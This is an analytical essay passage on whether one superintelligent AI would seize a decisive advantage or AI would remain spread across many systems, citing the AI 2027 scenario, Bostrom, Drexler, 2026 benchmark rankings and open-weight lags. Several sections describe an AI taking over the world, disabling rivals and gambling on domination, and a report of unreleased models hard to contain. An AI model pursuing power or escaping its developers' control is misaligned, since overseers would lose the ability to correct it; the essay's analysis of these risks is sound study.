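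In *AI 2027*, each government adopts superintelligent systems quickly because it fears that the other will get ahead. Both set up special zones without the usual regulations, where the systems direct human workers in building robot factories. *AI 2027* compares this with how countries converted their factories to war production in the Second World War, and notes that a car factory already produces about its own weight in cars in less than a year. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month.

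This answers the claim that adoption must always take decades, but it does much less to show that a lead of a few months would be decisive. Even in the scenario, two and a half years pass between the arrival of superintelligence in December 2027 and the takeover in mid-2030, and the Chinese system is still a rival for much of that time. An American cyberattack on DeepCent does little damage because DeepCent's engineers have cut its main site off from the internet. Christiano thinks a company that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets confiscated by the state than to seize everyone else's.

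The argument that the first superintelligence would dominate therefore depends on its having a quick way to disable well-defended rivals. If such a method exists, slow adoption elsewhere in the economy makes little difference, but otherwise rivals have time to catch up while the leader is still turning its capability into power. Neither the experts who expect slow adoption nor those who expect a takeover have shown whether such a method exists.

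### Stopping rivals and staying in charge

A leader who had such a method would still have to decide to use it. Bostrom's book argues that a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to turn a decisive advantage into a singleton. Governments tend to avoid enormous gambles. One of Grace's readers gave the example of a plan with a 50% chance of world domination and a 50% chance of national destruction. The United States would probably have turned it down in 1945, but an AI that cared only about the expected result, and valued domination highly enough, might accept. A group of people also has to worry about disloyal members, which may be less of a problem for an AI made up of copies of itself.

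The victor could leave other AIs running and interfere only with those that became too powerful. It would have to find secret projects, which could be hard to spot because a defector from a shared AI programme might need only a few stolen files and some chips. Bostrom expects better surveillance to help a singleton form, while wider use of encryption would make centralised control harder.

He also suggests that a singleton might last indefinitely. When a state today adopts ruinous policies, its people may emigrate or copy their neighbours, and stronger states may overtake or invade it. A worldwide singleton would have no neighbours, so if its security technology could also prevent revolts, nothing would be left to remove it. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because no ruler has ever had such technology. To last, an AI that kept redesigning itself would also have to preserve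 its aims each time, and its copies would have to keep agreeing with one another.

Efforts to prevent all this could themselves produce something close to a singleton. Yudkowsky now wants an international treaty that would ban anyone from building a superintelligence. The computer scientist Mark Miller, who debated him in a conversation described in the Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, thinks a pause would make an AI singleton more likely, and considers that the greatest danger. The *AI 2027* team has proposed a less absolute plan, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), in which several companies in several countries would keep developing AI, but at a slower pace that the United States and China could verify. An agreement strong enough to stop every state and company from racing ahead, and to survive any attempt to leave it, would itself come close to being a singleton under Bostrom's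 definition, with governments in charge.

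## Why some expect intelligence to stay spread across many systems

Hanson's economic argument against a takeover by one project was that projects that trade what they learn will outgrow one that keeps to itself. Other writers reach a similar conclusion from how engineers build AI, or from what intelligence is. Eric Drexler thinks many limited systems could do everything people want from a single superintelligent agent. Kevin Kelly denies that anyone can rank minds on one scale. Three researchers on a Google team regard intelligence as a product of social life, and two philosophers argue that mixed teams find what the best individual misses. All of them expect many systems, but it is less clear that their arguments give reason to expect power to be spread as well.

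### Research as a collection of services

Vinge had criticised Drexler's early plan for confining superhuman machines, and Drexler later questioned whether anyone would need to build one. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he calls his alternative Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a task that a system performs for someone, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft part. The services are comprehensive because together they cover every task, including developing new services.

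Drexler argues that advances in AI will let people gradually automate and speed up human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. This would produce the feedback loop Good described without needing his ultraintelligent machine. One program searches for better network designs, another tunes the training settings, and others write tests or lay out chips. None of them has to understand the whole process or rewrite its own code. Drexler points out that AI research already advances this way, through loosely connected groups without central direction.

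Drexler's main example of a service that could be superhuman and still limited is translation. A superb translation system might need knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but it would take in one text, put out another and stop. If developers train it for both quality and efficiency, they penalise any computation used for something else. Drexler concludes that stronger optimisation for a bounded task narrows what a system does, leaving its components no time to pursue unrelated goals such as world domination.

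He also separates learning from doing. A person learns on the job, but an AI developer can train a system in one place and send out fixed copies. If a thousand self-driving cars send their data to one training centre, the company gathers experience a thousand times as fast as with one car, and the cars don't need to be able to improve themselves.

Drexler sees little practical reason to build a general agent that modifies itself, since anyone able to build one would already have tools that could produce the same services directly. He still thinks people will probably build such agents unless someone prevents it, because many have long wanted to. But he expects the world to have superhuman services before these agents arrive.

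*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, poses a dilemma for this view. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with one integrated agent. Running a company, for example, may mean handling a lawsuit one week and a flooded factory the next. A set of narrow services would need a coordinator that understood all of them and could plan years ahead, and that coordinator would be a lot like the agent Drexler hoped to do without.

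Drexler answers that people can keep making the strategic decisions. Speed matters less for these than in a dogfight or a stock trade, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. This may work for a while, but a chief executive who approves every suggestion because it is always better than the alternatives is no longer deciding very much.

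### General models doing bounded jobs

Developers came to build AI services on foundation models, which they train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. Most readers of Drexler's report had expected developers to train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy, according to *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post written more than four years later. In 2019 Drexler found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across the whole of human knowledge. A few years later a single language model could translate, write programs and explain organic chemistry. The report missed this major development, though the post's writer still accepts much of it.

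Drexler was more accurate about how the work would be organised. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of essays, he says that systems made of several components have become dominant, that the central problem is now orchestration, or dividing a job among those components, and that most so-called agents carry out tasks that people give them. In *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credits Drexler with seeing before ChatGPT that powerful AI would first appear as many interacting services. Drexler is not a neutral judge of his own forecasts, but they fit the way Anthropic works, where people still choose what to try and no program is rewriting itself on its own.

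The agents of 2025 and 2026 fit Drexler's picture less well in another respect. A translation has no intermediate goals, but an agent doing one of METR's longer tasks has to choose most of the steps for itself. Many people also want agents with no fixed end point. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, mention OpenClaw, an open-source platform for general-purpose agents that persist on a user's computer. People now want agents quite often, and *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his work, lists when people would want them among the important questions he says little about.

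So far, developers have combined many skills in one model and divided the work among copies of it. Ngo's integrated system and Drexler's division of labour therefore both exist, the first within the model and the second among its copies. This arrangement is less dispersed than it looks, because a thousand services that run on one company's model all depend on that company.

### Smarter along which dimension?

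Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, that intelligence has many dimensions, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and memory, and that different minds have them in different proportions. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, and a squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" does not refer to a real point on any scale. He expected engineers to create many new kinds of thinking, each good at different things, rather than a single superintelligence. Evans and colleagues likewise call intelligence "high-dimensional".

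He is right that intelligence can't always be ranked on a single scale. Suppose a person scores 5, 5 and 5 on three abilities and a machine scores 9, 9 and 2. Which one is ahead overall depends on how much weight we give each ability. With more abilities, either one is less likely to be ahead on all of them. If a machine had an even chance of beating a given person on each of ten unrelated abilities, it would beat that person on all ten about once in a thousand times.

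But abilities are related. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and something similar seems to hold for AI models. Otherwise METR's combined index of benchmarks would be of little use. Engineers also choose what to improve, so if the third ability is holding a product back, they work on that. Once the machine reaches 9, 9 and 6, it beats the person on all three abilities. Superintelligence was always a claim about many tasks, so it can be judged this way, without a single scale.

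Kelly's stronger argument is that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind built to do everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. This is true when power and space are fixed, but a data centre has far more of both than a brain. A general system running in one might outperform people at everything while still doing most things worse than specialised machines. It can also use those machines, as when a language model that is bad at long multiplication calls a calculator.

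Winning a contest for power does not require superiority at everything. People are much worse than squirrels at finding buried nuts, but people decide whether to cut down the woods where squirrels live. Only some abilities would decide the contest, and nobody knows exactly which ones.

Kelly's argument strengthens the objection that Good and Chalmers had no scale for measuring intelligence. It also fits the present well, since the abilities of AI models are so uneven that their owners still need people. This gives people some bargaining power, but only as long as the models' weaknesses remain.

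### Intelligence as something groups do

In an essay published in March 2026, Evans and colleagues call the picture of one titanic mind pulling itself up to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong", because they think intelligence has always come from interaction. They argue that each earlier intelligence explosion created a new social unit that could think in ways its members could not, and that none came from better individual brains.

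In Evans and colleagues' history of intelligence, primate intelligence grew with the size of the group and had little to do with how hard the habitat was. Language then let knowledge accumulate over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy stored some of this intelligence outside people's heads. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. Language models continue the sequence because developers train them on the written record of human exchange. Evans and colleagues expect the next step to be a mixed society of about eight billion people and eventually trillions of AI agents, which would form and dissolve teams as the work required. They compare this society's growth to that of a city.

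Much of this is convincing as a description of how people became powerful, and it agrees with Hanson's view that culture set humans apart from chimpanzees. But the history is more complicated than the essay suggests. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar's hypothesis about primate groups links larger groups to larger brains, so individual brains did improve. Better brains and better societies probably helped each other develop.

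The inference from past to future is even weaker. People had to specialise and talk because no one can learn everything in a lifetime and skills pass slowly between people. A developer can add more chips to a system, or copy everything one system has learned into another in seconds. Some of the pressures that made human intelligence social may therefore be much weaker for machines.

Social intelligence has often served a few people at the top. The scribe's accounts helped whoever controlled the granary. Writing and bureaucracy let rulers tax and command far more people than any chief could know in person. If AI repeats that pattern, one government could rule an immensely complex society of agents.

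### Voices inside one model

The most concrete evidence in the essay comes from an experiment by Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), including Evans and Agüera y Arcas, reported in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. The group gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction-following to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models trained mainly to follow instructions. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted signs of conversation in the working: asking and answering questions, changing perspective, disagreeing, and reconciling opposed views.

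The reasoning models' working looked much more like a discussion. After allowing for its length and the difficulty of each problem, DeepSeek-R1's working was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. The gaps for QwQ-32B were 46 and 38 points. Gemini also sorted the text into voices with different personalities and expertise. In one chemistry problem it identified five, including a sceptical checker and a voice that recalled similar reactions.

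To test whether the conversation helps, Kim and colleagues intervened in a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, which developers had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. A sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into thousands of features, had identified one that is active on words like "Oh!" when a speaker is surprised. The researchers strengthened this feature while the model played Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to reach a target number. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy on 1,024 puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four signs of conversation became more common.

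In a separate experiment, they trained a model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% over 250 training steps. Questions and disagreements became more frequent during training, although the researchers never rewarded them. They also first trained some models on written dialogues and others on monologues about the same problems, before reinforcement learning. After 40 steps, the dialogue version had reached 38% accuracy and the monologue version 28%. In a second family of models, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

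Amplifying a feature for surprise doubled the model's accuracy, which is striking, but what the feature does is less clear. Weakening it lowered accuracy only to 23.8%, so the model did nearly as well as before with less internal argument. Strengthening it added almost six checks of the answer per problem, but only about one change of perspective. In the researchers' statistical analysis, checking and similar habits account for less than a quarter of the improvement, but the analysis can't establish that a society of voices accounts for the rest.

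The identification of separate voices depends on how Gemini interprets the text. Kim and colleagues validated Gemini on transcripts of human debates, where it assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. Every debate had at least two speakers, so the validation doesn't show how many voices Gemini would find in the notes of one person working through a problem. Evans and colleagues write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the reasoning models' advantage. But the interventions were on much smaller models, and the evidence for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B is a statistical association.

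Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the voices inside one model are a simulated group or one mind imagining a group. Either way, the voices hardly count as plurality in the distribution of power, because they share one set of parameters and one operator controls them and can switch them all off together. None of them can leave, keep a secret from the operator or withhold its work.

The head-start experiment even suggests the opposite. A larger model wrote the dialogues by playing several characters, and a single small model learned to reproduce the exchange on its own. If a debate among many systems produces better reasoning, a developer may be able to train one system to reason that way and stop running the debate.

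### Why a mixed team can beat the best experts

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that a model debating itself is a poor substitute for a real debate, because its criticism comes from the same training as its mistakes. If the training data lacked a particular chemical interaction, the model will usually miss that interaction when it checks its answer too. They make the same objection to mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network. Drexler had cited these models as a sign that AI systems divide labour naturally. Singer and Garzino Demo reply that developers train all the parts together towards one goal, so the parts miss the same things.

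The philosophers want groups of models that differ in data, design and instructions. They expect such groups to search more widely and keep unpopular ideas alive for longer. A group can also include both cautious and bold members, while few individuals manage to be both. Their best example is research on stomach ulcers. In the 1950s an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and most researchers settled on excess acid. A few kept studying bacteria and turned out to be right in the 1980s. A community of identical researchers, however brilliant, might have dropped the idea.

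For a general reason to expect this, Singer and Garzino Demo rely on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. It concerns a set of possible solutions, each with a score that everyone can see, and a large pool of problem solvers who take turns improving on the current solution. Hong and Page assume that:

1. No solver ever moves to a worse solution.
2. No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
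3. Wherever the group gets stuck short of the best solution, some type of solver in the pool could improve on it.
4. One type of solver has the highest average score.

Under these assumptions, if the pool of solvers is big enough, a large enough group picked from it at random will outperform an equally large group of the individually best solvers. The example below has four solutions and three types of solver. Each entry is the score a solver ends with working alone.

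| Starting solution | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, worth 40 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| B, worth 60 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| C, worth 80 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| D, worth 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 95 | 75 | 85 |

P is the best solver and Q is the worst, but Q is the right partner for P because it can get past C, where both P and R get stuck. P and Q together always reach 100, while the two strongest types together still average 95.

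Suppose the pool contains a thousand solvers, about a third of each type. The best twenty are all copies of P, and they average 95. Twenty picked at random will almost certainly include both P and Q, so they average 100. But a random pair does worse than the best pair, averaging only about 92, because it may well be two Qs.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson published a severe criticism of the theorem in 2014. She pointed out that it also requires that no two solutions have the same score, but she objected more strongly that the corrected theorem is trivial. The third assumption guarantees that a big enough random group can always find the next improvement, and the size of the pool guarantees that the "best" group consists of clones. The result is that a complete set of skills beats many copies of an incomplete one, which reveals little about diversity, and Thompson objected to applying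 it to universities or companies. She also thought that a computer simulation in the article that presented the theorem showed the value of randomness, which computer scientists already knew.

In a 2019 paper, Singer defended the diversity reading of the simulation. The same year, he and several colleagues found that the result depends on the kind of problem. When the scores are close to random, a solver's past success is a poor guide to how it will do next, and mixed groups do better than groups of experts. On smoother problems, where nearby solutions have similar scores, expertise carries over and groups of experts can do better.

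Thompson is right that the theorem proves little about people. No employer has twenty identical copies of the best candidate, but an AI company could run a million copies of its best model. The theorem's strangest assumption therefore fits machines better than people, and a company that runs only its top model may well get stuck where P does.

Another of the theorem's assumptions, that everyone sees at once whether a new solution is better, fits machines badly. In research, that judgment is often the hard part, as the lucky training runs in Epoch AI's test showed. A diverse team would generate more ideas, but somebody would still have to work out which were good and which had only been lucky.

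Singer and Garzino Demo offer no experiment in which a mixed team of AI models makes a discovery that the best single model misses. They are also slightly inconsistent about what counts as mixed. They dismiss a model that plays its own devil's advocate, but later accept teams made from one model instructed to play different roles, such as an economist and a political theorist. Both members of such a team would have the same gap in their knowledge of chemistry.

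### Many parts, one owner

The number of AI designs in use can differ from the number of groups that control them. One company could control a million agents of a hundred different designs. Or twenty countries could each run a copy of the same open-weight model, which anyone can download. Their systems would all have the same blind spots, but no country could switch off another's.

Drexler writes that automated research is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation. If progress accelerates and depends on tools that each company keeps to itself, wide gaps could open between companies, and the strongest capabilities could end up with one leader. His example of the cars already favours a single leader, because the company with the most cars on the road learns fastest. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* lists another question he leaves largely open, which is what to make of models so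 large that only a few companies can compete. Drexler does argue that the world's total AI capacity will greatly exceed that of any one system, which would make it hard for a single program to escape and overpower everything else. But that is little reassurance if one owner holds half of the total, as officials plan for OpenBrain in *AI 2027*.

Kelly's argument suggests that power would be spread out if different owners led on different dimensions of intelligence, since each would have something the others need. But one rich owner could collect a specialist for every dimension. One company could also own the teams that Singer and Garzino Demo recommend. They imagine whole scientific communities of AI agents, with artificial journals, research institutions and funding agencies, all of which could run in that company's data centres. Their argument gives the company a good reason to build models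 that disagree. It supports having many owners only if one company can't produce enough disagreement by itself, perhaps because its models all come from the same staff, data and methods.

Evans and colleagues want governments to have AI systems that check the systems used by companies and by other branches of government. They cite the founders of the United States, who set each branch to watch the others. But the founders had to write that arrangement into a constitution, since it didn't arise simply because Americans were social and thought better in groups.

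Of the arguments that intelligence will stay spread across many systems, only Hanson's is mainly about who owns the systems. It depends on whether separate projects can buy, copy or trade what the leader knows, which in turn depends on factors such as chip prices, the secrecy of methods and the law. A company with a million cooperating agents and no need to trade with anyone would fit Drexler's model of automated research but refute Hanson's argument.

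## Whether AI in 2026 is one system or many

No AI system rules the world in 2026, but that is weak evidence against the vision of a single superintelligence, which is about the future. A better test is whether one system's lead over the others is growing. Public rankings and release dates partly answer this, but unreleased models are much harder to judge.

### First place at the frontier

If one company were pulling further ahead of its rivals, its models would stay in first place, its margin would widen, and the others would take longer and longer to match its earlier scores. The easiest record to follow is the Intelligence Index, a single score that the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) computes from many benchmarks. The fifth version, launched on 27 October, uses nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge.

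| Date in 2026 | First place | Second place | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), 50 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic), 49 | 1 |
| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google), 57 | Claude Opus 4.6, 53 | 4 |
| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | GPT-6 Astra, 57 | 1 |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 1 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 60 | 5 |
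| 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra, about 62 | 3 |

The January scores (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*) and the February ones come from older versions of the index with different tests, so a 57 in February isn't comparable to a 57 in October. But first place changed hands under every version. Claude Opus 5.5 led the new index for one day before Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Twelve days later, Anthropic regained first place by five points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI cut that lead to about three points within eight days (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The next day, Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence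 with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

Google lost and regained first place in AI rankings in 2026. In February it led by four points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By early September its best model ranked tenth and its next flagship was months late, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). By the end of that month it had tied GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and four weeks later it was first again. If being ahead reliably helped a company get further ahead, Google should not have dropped so far, and it should not have recovered once it was behind. However, the argument for a single winner is about AI that does most of the research, and AI does more of the research now than it did in February.

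Small leads can also fall within the margin of error. In Epoch AI's May data for its capability index, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155, and the margins of error for all four overlapped. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index by October.

A company can raise its model's score by letting it compute for longer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task on the index, about four times as much as Neon, so some of its lead may come from higher spending.

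No model is best at everything either. When Artificial Analysis launched the new index, Opus 5.5 came first on three of the nine tests. Five other models, including one from Meta and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the remaining six. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, such as chip design and biology, that they consider the most valuable for frontier AI. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but thought it was bad at software engineering.

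The competition is close, but only a few companies are at the top. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held the first three places in both January and November.

### The open-weight lag

If the leaders were pulling away from the rest, open-weight models would be falling further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by how many days earlier a closed model reached the same score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

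Some earlier estimates are in the same range. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January, equal to 8 points on its index, or roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of 4.4 months, calculated from METR's data on task length.

The open models are further behind on other tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A British government institute had estimated four to seven months, though, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August. On a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, the lag is about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

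One likely reason for the disagreement is whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates their models' scores. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private questions or answers, the change widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released. The best model that people could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader.

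At METR's latest doubling time, a ten-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about seven times as long as the best open model can. It is hard to tell whether the lag is growing. Mozilla estimated that task lengths doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But if task lengths for closed models now double every 3.6 months, open models will never catch up at their old pace.

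Open weights are still the best evidence for the plural vision, because no developer can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A government or a hospital can keep running its copy whatever happens to the model's developer. But this protection covers only models already released, and developers decide each time whether to release the next one. Alibaba has released the weights of many of its Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists its larger Qwen3-Max as available only through an online service.

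### Models that outsiders can't test

The public rankings leave out the strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and have found them difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

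One company could therefore be far ahead even though the public rankings show a close race. At least two companies appear to have such unreleased models, since both have mathematical results from them. But no public test compares these models, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap between them is.

Unreleased models also make the open-weight lag longer than it looks. Estimates usually start from a closed model's release date. If its developer had already been using it for three months, an open model that arrives four months after the release is seven months behind.

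Mills reports a debate over whether AI companies should stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. The motive is safety, but doing so would concentrate power. Customers could no longer rent the best systems, rivals would have less to learn from, and rankings would compare only the models that companies were willing to show. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

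### Who has the chips

A company that was extending its lead might also acquire chips faster than anyone else, until its rivals could no longer train competitive models. The supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips, and Nvidia sells more AI chips than any other company. But these suppliers serve many competing customers, which helps rivals keep up. A government that controlled their sales could decide which AI companies are able to compete.

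Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are among the largest owners of finished AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, partly from companies that also compete with them. This dependence gives the chip owners influence over the leading developers, which a ranking of models doesn't show.

A large stock of chips has not guaranteed a lasting lead, though. Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 calculations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, but marks this figure as speculative. It estimates that Moonshot used about 6 × 10^24, roughly one eighty-sixth as many, to train Kimi K2.5, released six and a half months later. Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch's index, and Kimi K2.5 scored 148. Moonshot presumably made up for the difference in computing power by using methods that had improved by then, some of them developed by others.

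Chips may matter more once AI does most of the research. If extra labour is a poor substitute for computing power, the company with the most chips will benefit most, but for now several rich companies own the chips.

### Twenty-one models with similar values

Counting companies and models reveals little if the models all give the same answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four replies. Three of the replies expressed different values, ranging from traditional and religious to secular on one scale and from economic and physical security to self-expression on another. The fourth was a standard reply from one of Meta's models. The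 21 models wrote their own answers to the same requests, and GPT-4o judged which values those answers expressed.

People in every country varied widely in how secular and how self-expressive their answers were. In English, all 21 models answered almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people scored in the models' range, even on a generous count that includes everyone who scored at least as high on both measures as the models' lowest scores. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional answers.

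Some of the variety among people is probably noise, since each person made only a few choices on each scale. But noise can't explain why every model leaned the same way.

The models could express other values when asked. With ordinary sampling, a set of four answers from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. When the researchers asked for four answers with diverse values, this rose to 60%. Answers collected this way from one model worked better than ordinary answers from all 21 for teaching a model what different people prefer.

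The study covers values in everyday answers, but models differ in other ways. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the answer to a factual question. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%.

How well one model can check another depends mostly on whether they get the same questions wrong. Suppose three models each get 10% of questions wrong. All three will be wrong together on one question in a thousand if their errors are independent, but on one in ten if their errors are identical, in which case asking all three is no better than asking one.

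Having many products that give similar answers is therefore a weak form of plurality. A customer who dislikes an answer can switch suppliers and get much the same one, and a newspaper and a ministry that consult different models may both receive the same bad advice. Some products run on other companies' models. GitHub's Copilot Fusion, for example, divides its work between models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Artificial Analysis. Similar systems can still have owners who refuse one another's demands. That independence matters a great deal in a struggle for power, but it does much less for people whose values the models rarely express.

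### What researchers expected

Emerj's *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton* describes interviews with 32 AI researchers who hold doctorates. About 58% expected AI to stay fragmented after the singularity, 21% expected it to unite, and 21% answered neither or both. These percentages fit 24 answers, split 14, 5 and 5, so there would have been no majority if two people had changed their minds. The researchers were not a random sample, and they included Robin Hanson, who had argued publicly for years that there would be many AIs rather than one. The article has no date, but its forecasts start in 2021 and it treats the arrival of 5G as current, so the interviews probably took place around 2020, before ChatGPT.

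The most common reason the researchers gave for expecting many systems was that competition would keep them apart. The sociologist James Hughes thought a Chinese government AI was unlikely to merge with one from Google. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy expected a unified superintelligence because developers would converge on the best algorithms and share data. Both have been partly right so far, since the models have come to give similar answers, but their owners are still rivals. None of the researchers who expected gradual progress thought AI would become one system, which fits the argument that a small lead becomes decisive only when progress is very fast.

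### A few makers and many users

None of these measures shows one system pulling away from the rest. The rankings, the unreleased models and the ownership of chips suggest that a few companies are powerful. Open-weight models let many people run AI independently, but their systems are weaker and they depend on a few developers for new ones. AI comes closest to being a single system in the values that different models' answers share, but no single owner controls all those models. If one company began to pull away, the first signs would probably appear in its unreleased models, and the public rankings would show the change late or not at all.

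## Plural AI as a political aim, and whether many systems are safer than one

A few companies lead AI in 2026, and nothing in the technology guarantees that several will still lead in ten years. Some people therefore treat the plural vision as a political aim that funders, governments and software designers have to build. They want people to have a say in how AI changes their lives, and many of them also believe that many AI systems would be safer than one. Someone could agree that people should have a say and still think the claim about safety is wrong.

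### An ideology or a set of tools

In March 2020 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, who both worked at Microsoft, argued in *Wired* that AI is an ideology and not a technology. They said its central belief is that a small technical elite can and should build systems that become independent of people and eventually replace them. You can describe the same translation program, trained on millions of sentences translated by people, as a machine that has mastered translation or as a way of recombining the translators' work. Only the second description suggests that the translators should be paid. Lanier and Weyl complained that the people who supply data and examples do real work without pay or credit.

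*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) turned the complaint into a programme. The group of seven included Weyl and James Evans, who later co-wrote the essay describing intelligence as a product of social life. They criticised what they called "actually existing AI", meaning the aims and habits of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's research laboratory. They thought all three wanted to build machines that would match and then surpass people, and that would need no human help.

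Siddarth and colleagues argue that these aims concentrate power even if nobody intends it. If engineers judge a system by how much it can do alone, they have a reason to put more money into the machine and to involve fewer people. Their example is Microsoft's investment of $1 billion in OpenAI, which had about 150 employees. That is nearly $7 million per person, roughly the ratio of Soviet investment in 1975 to the staff of Gosplan, the state planning agency. (They describe the money as paying for GPT-3, but Microsoft was funding the whole company.)

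They also blame weak wages on efforts to replace human workers. Automation displaces workers from some tasks, while new technology creates other tasks for them. In the United States these two effects roughly balanced from 1947 to 1987, and workers' share of income held steady. Then displacement sped up and new tasks appeared more slowly. By one estimate they cite, automation accounts for 50% to 70% of the rise in wage inequality. But they acknowledge that this automation mostly used older robotics, so it is only indirect evidence about the AI they were criticising.

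Siddarth and colleagues wanted "an ecology rather than an eschatology", meaning many kinds of technology growing side by side instead of a story about the end of the world as people know it. They asked researchers and funders to move money from centralised general intelligence to tools that help people create and cooperate. They had in mind research on pooling data, building machines that complement workers, and letting users take part in design. They wanted to follow the example of the personal computer, the internet, Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy.

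Five years later their record is mixed. They called the laboratories' approach unproductive, but it has since produced models that prove major theorems. They were closer to the truth about concentration, since three companies now hold the top places. But they also claimed that pursuing autonomous AI necessarily centralises decisions, and open-weight models are a counterexample, because they are general, increasingly autonomous, and available to anyone with enough hardware. Their own favourite examples also show that a technology can start out decentralised and end up with a few owners. Most personal computers came to depend on one company's operating system, and they complain in the paper that a short list of companies "can essentially dictate the terms of online life".

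### Audrey Tang's reply to the singularity

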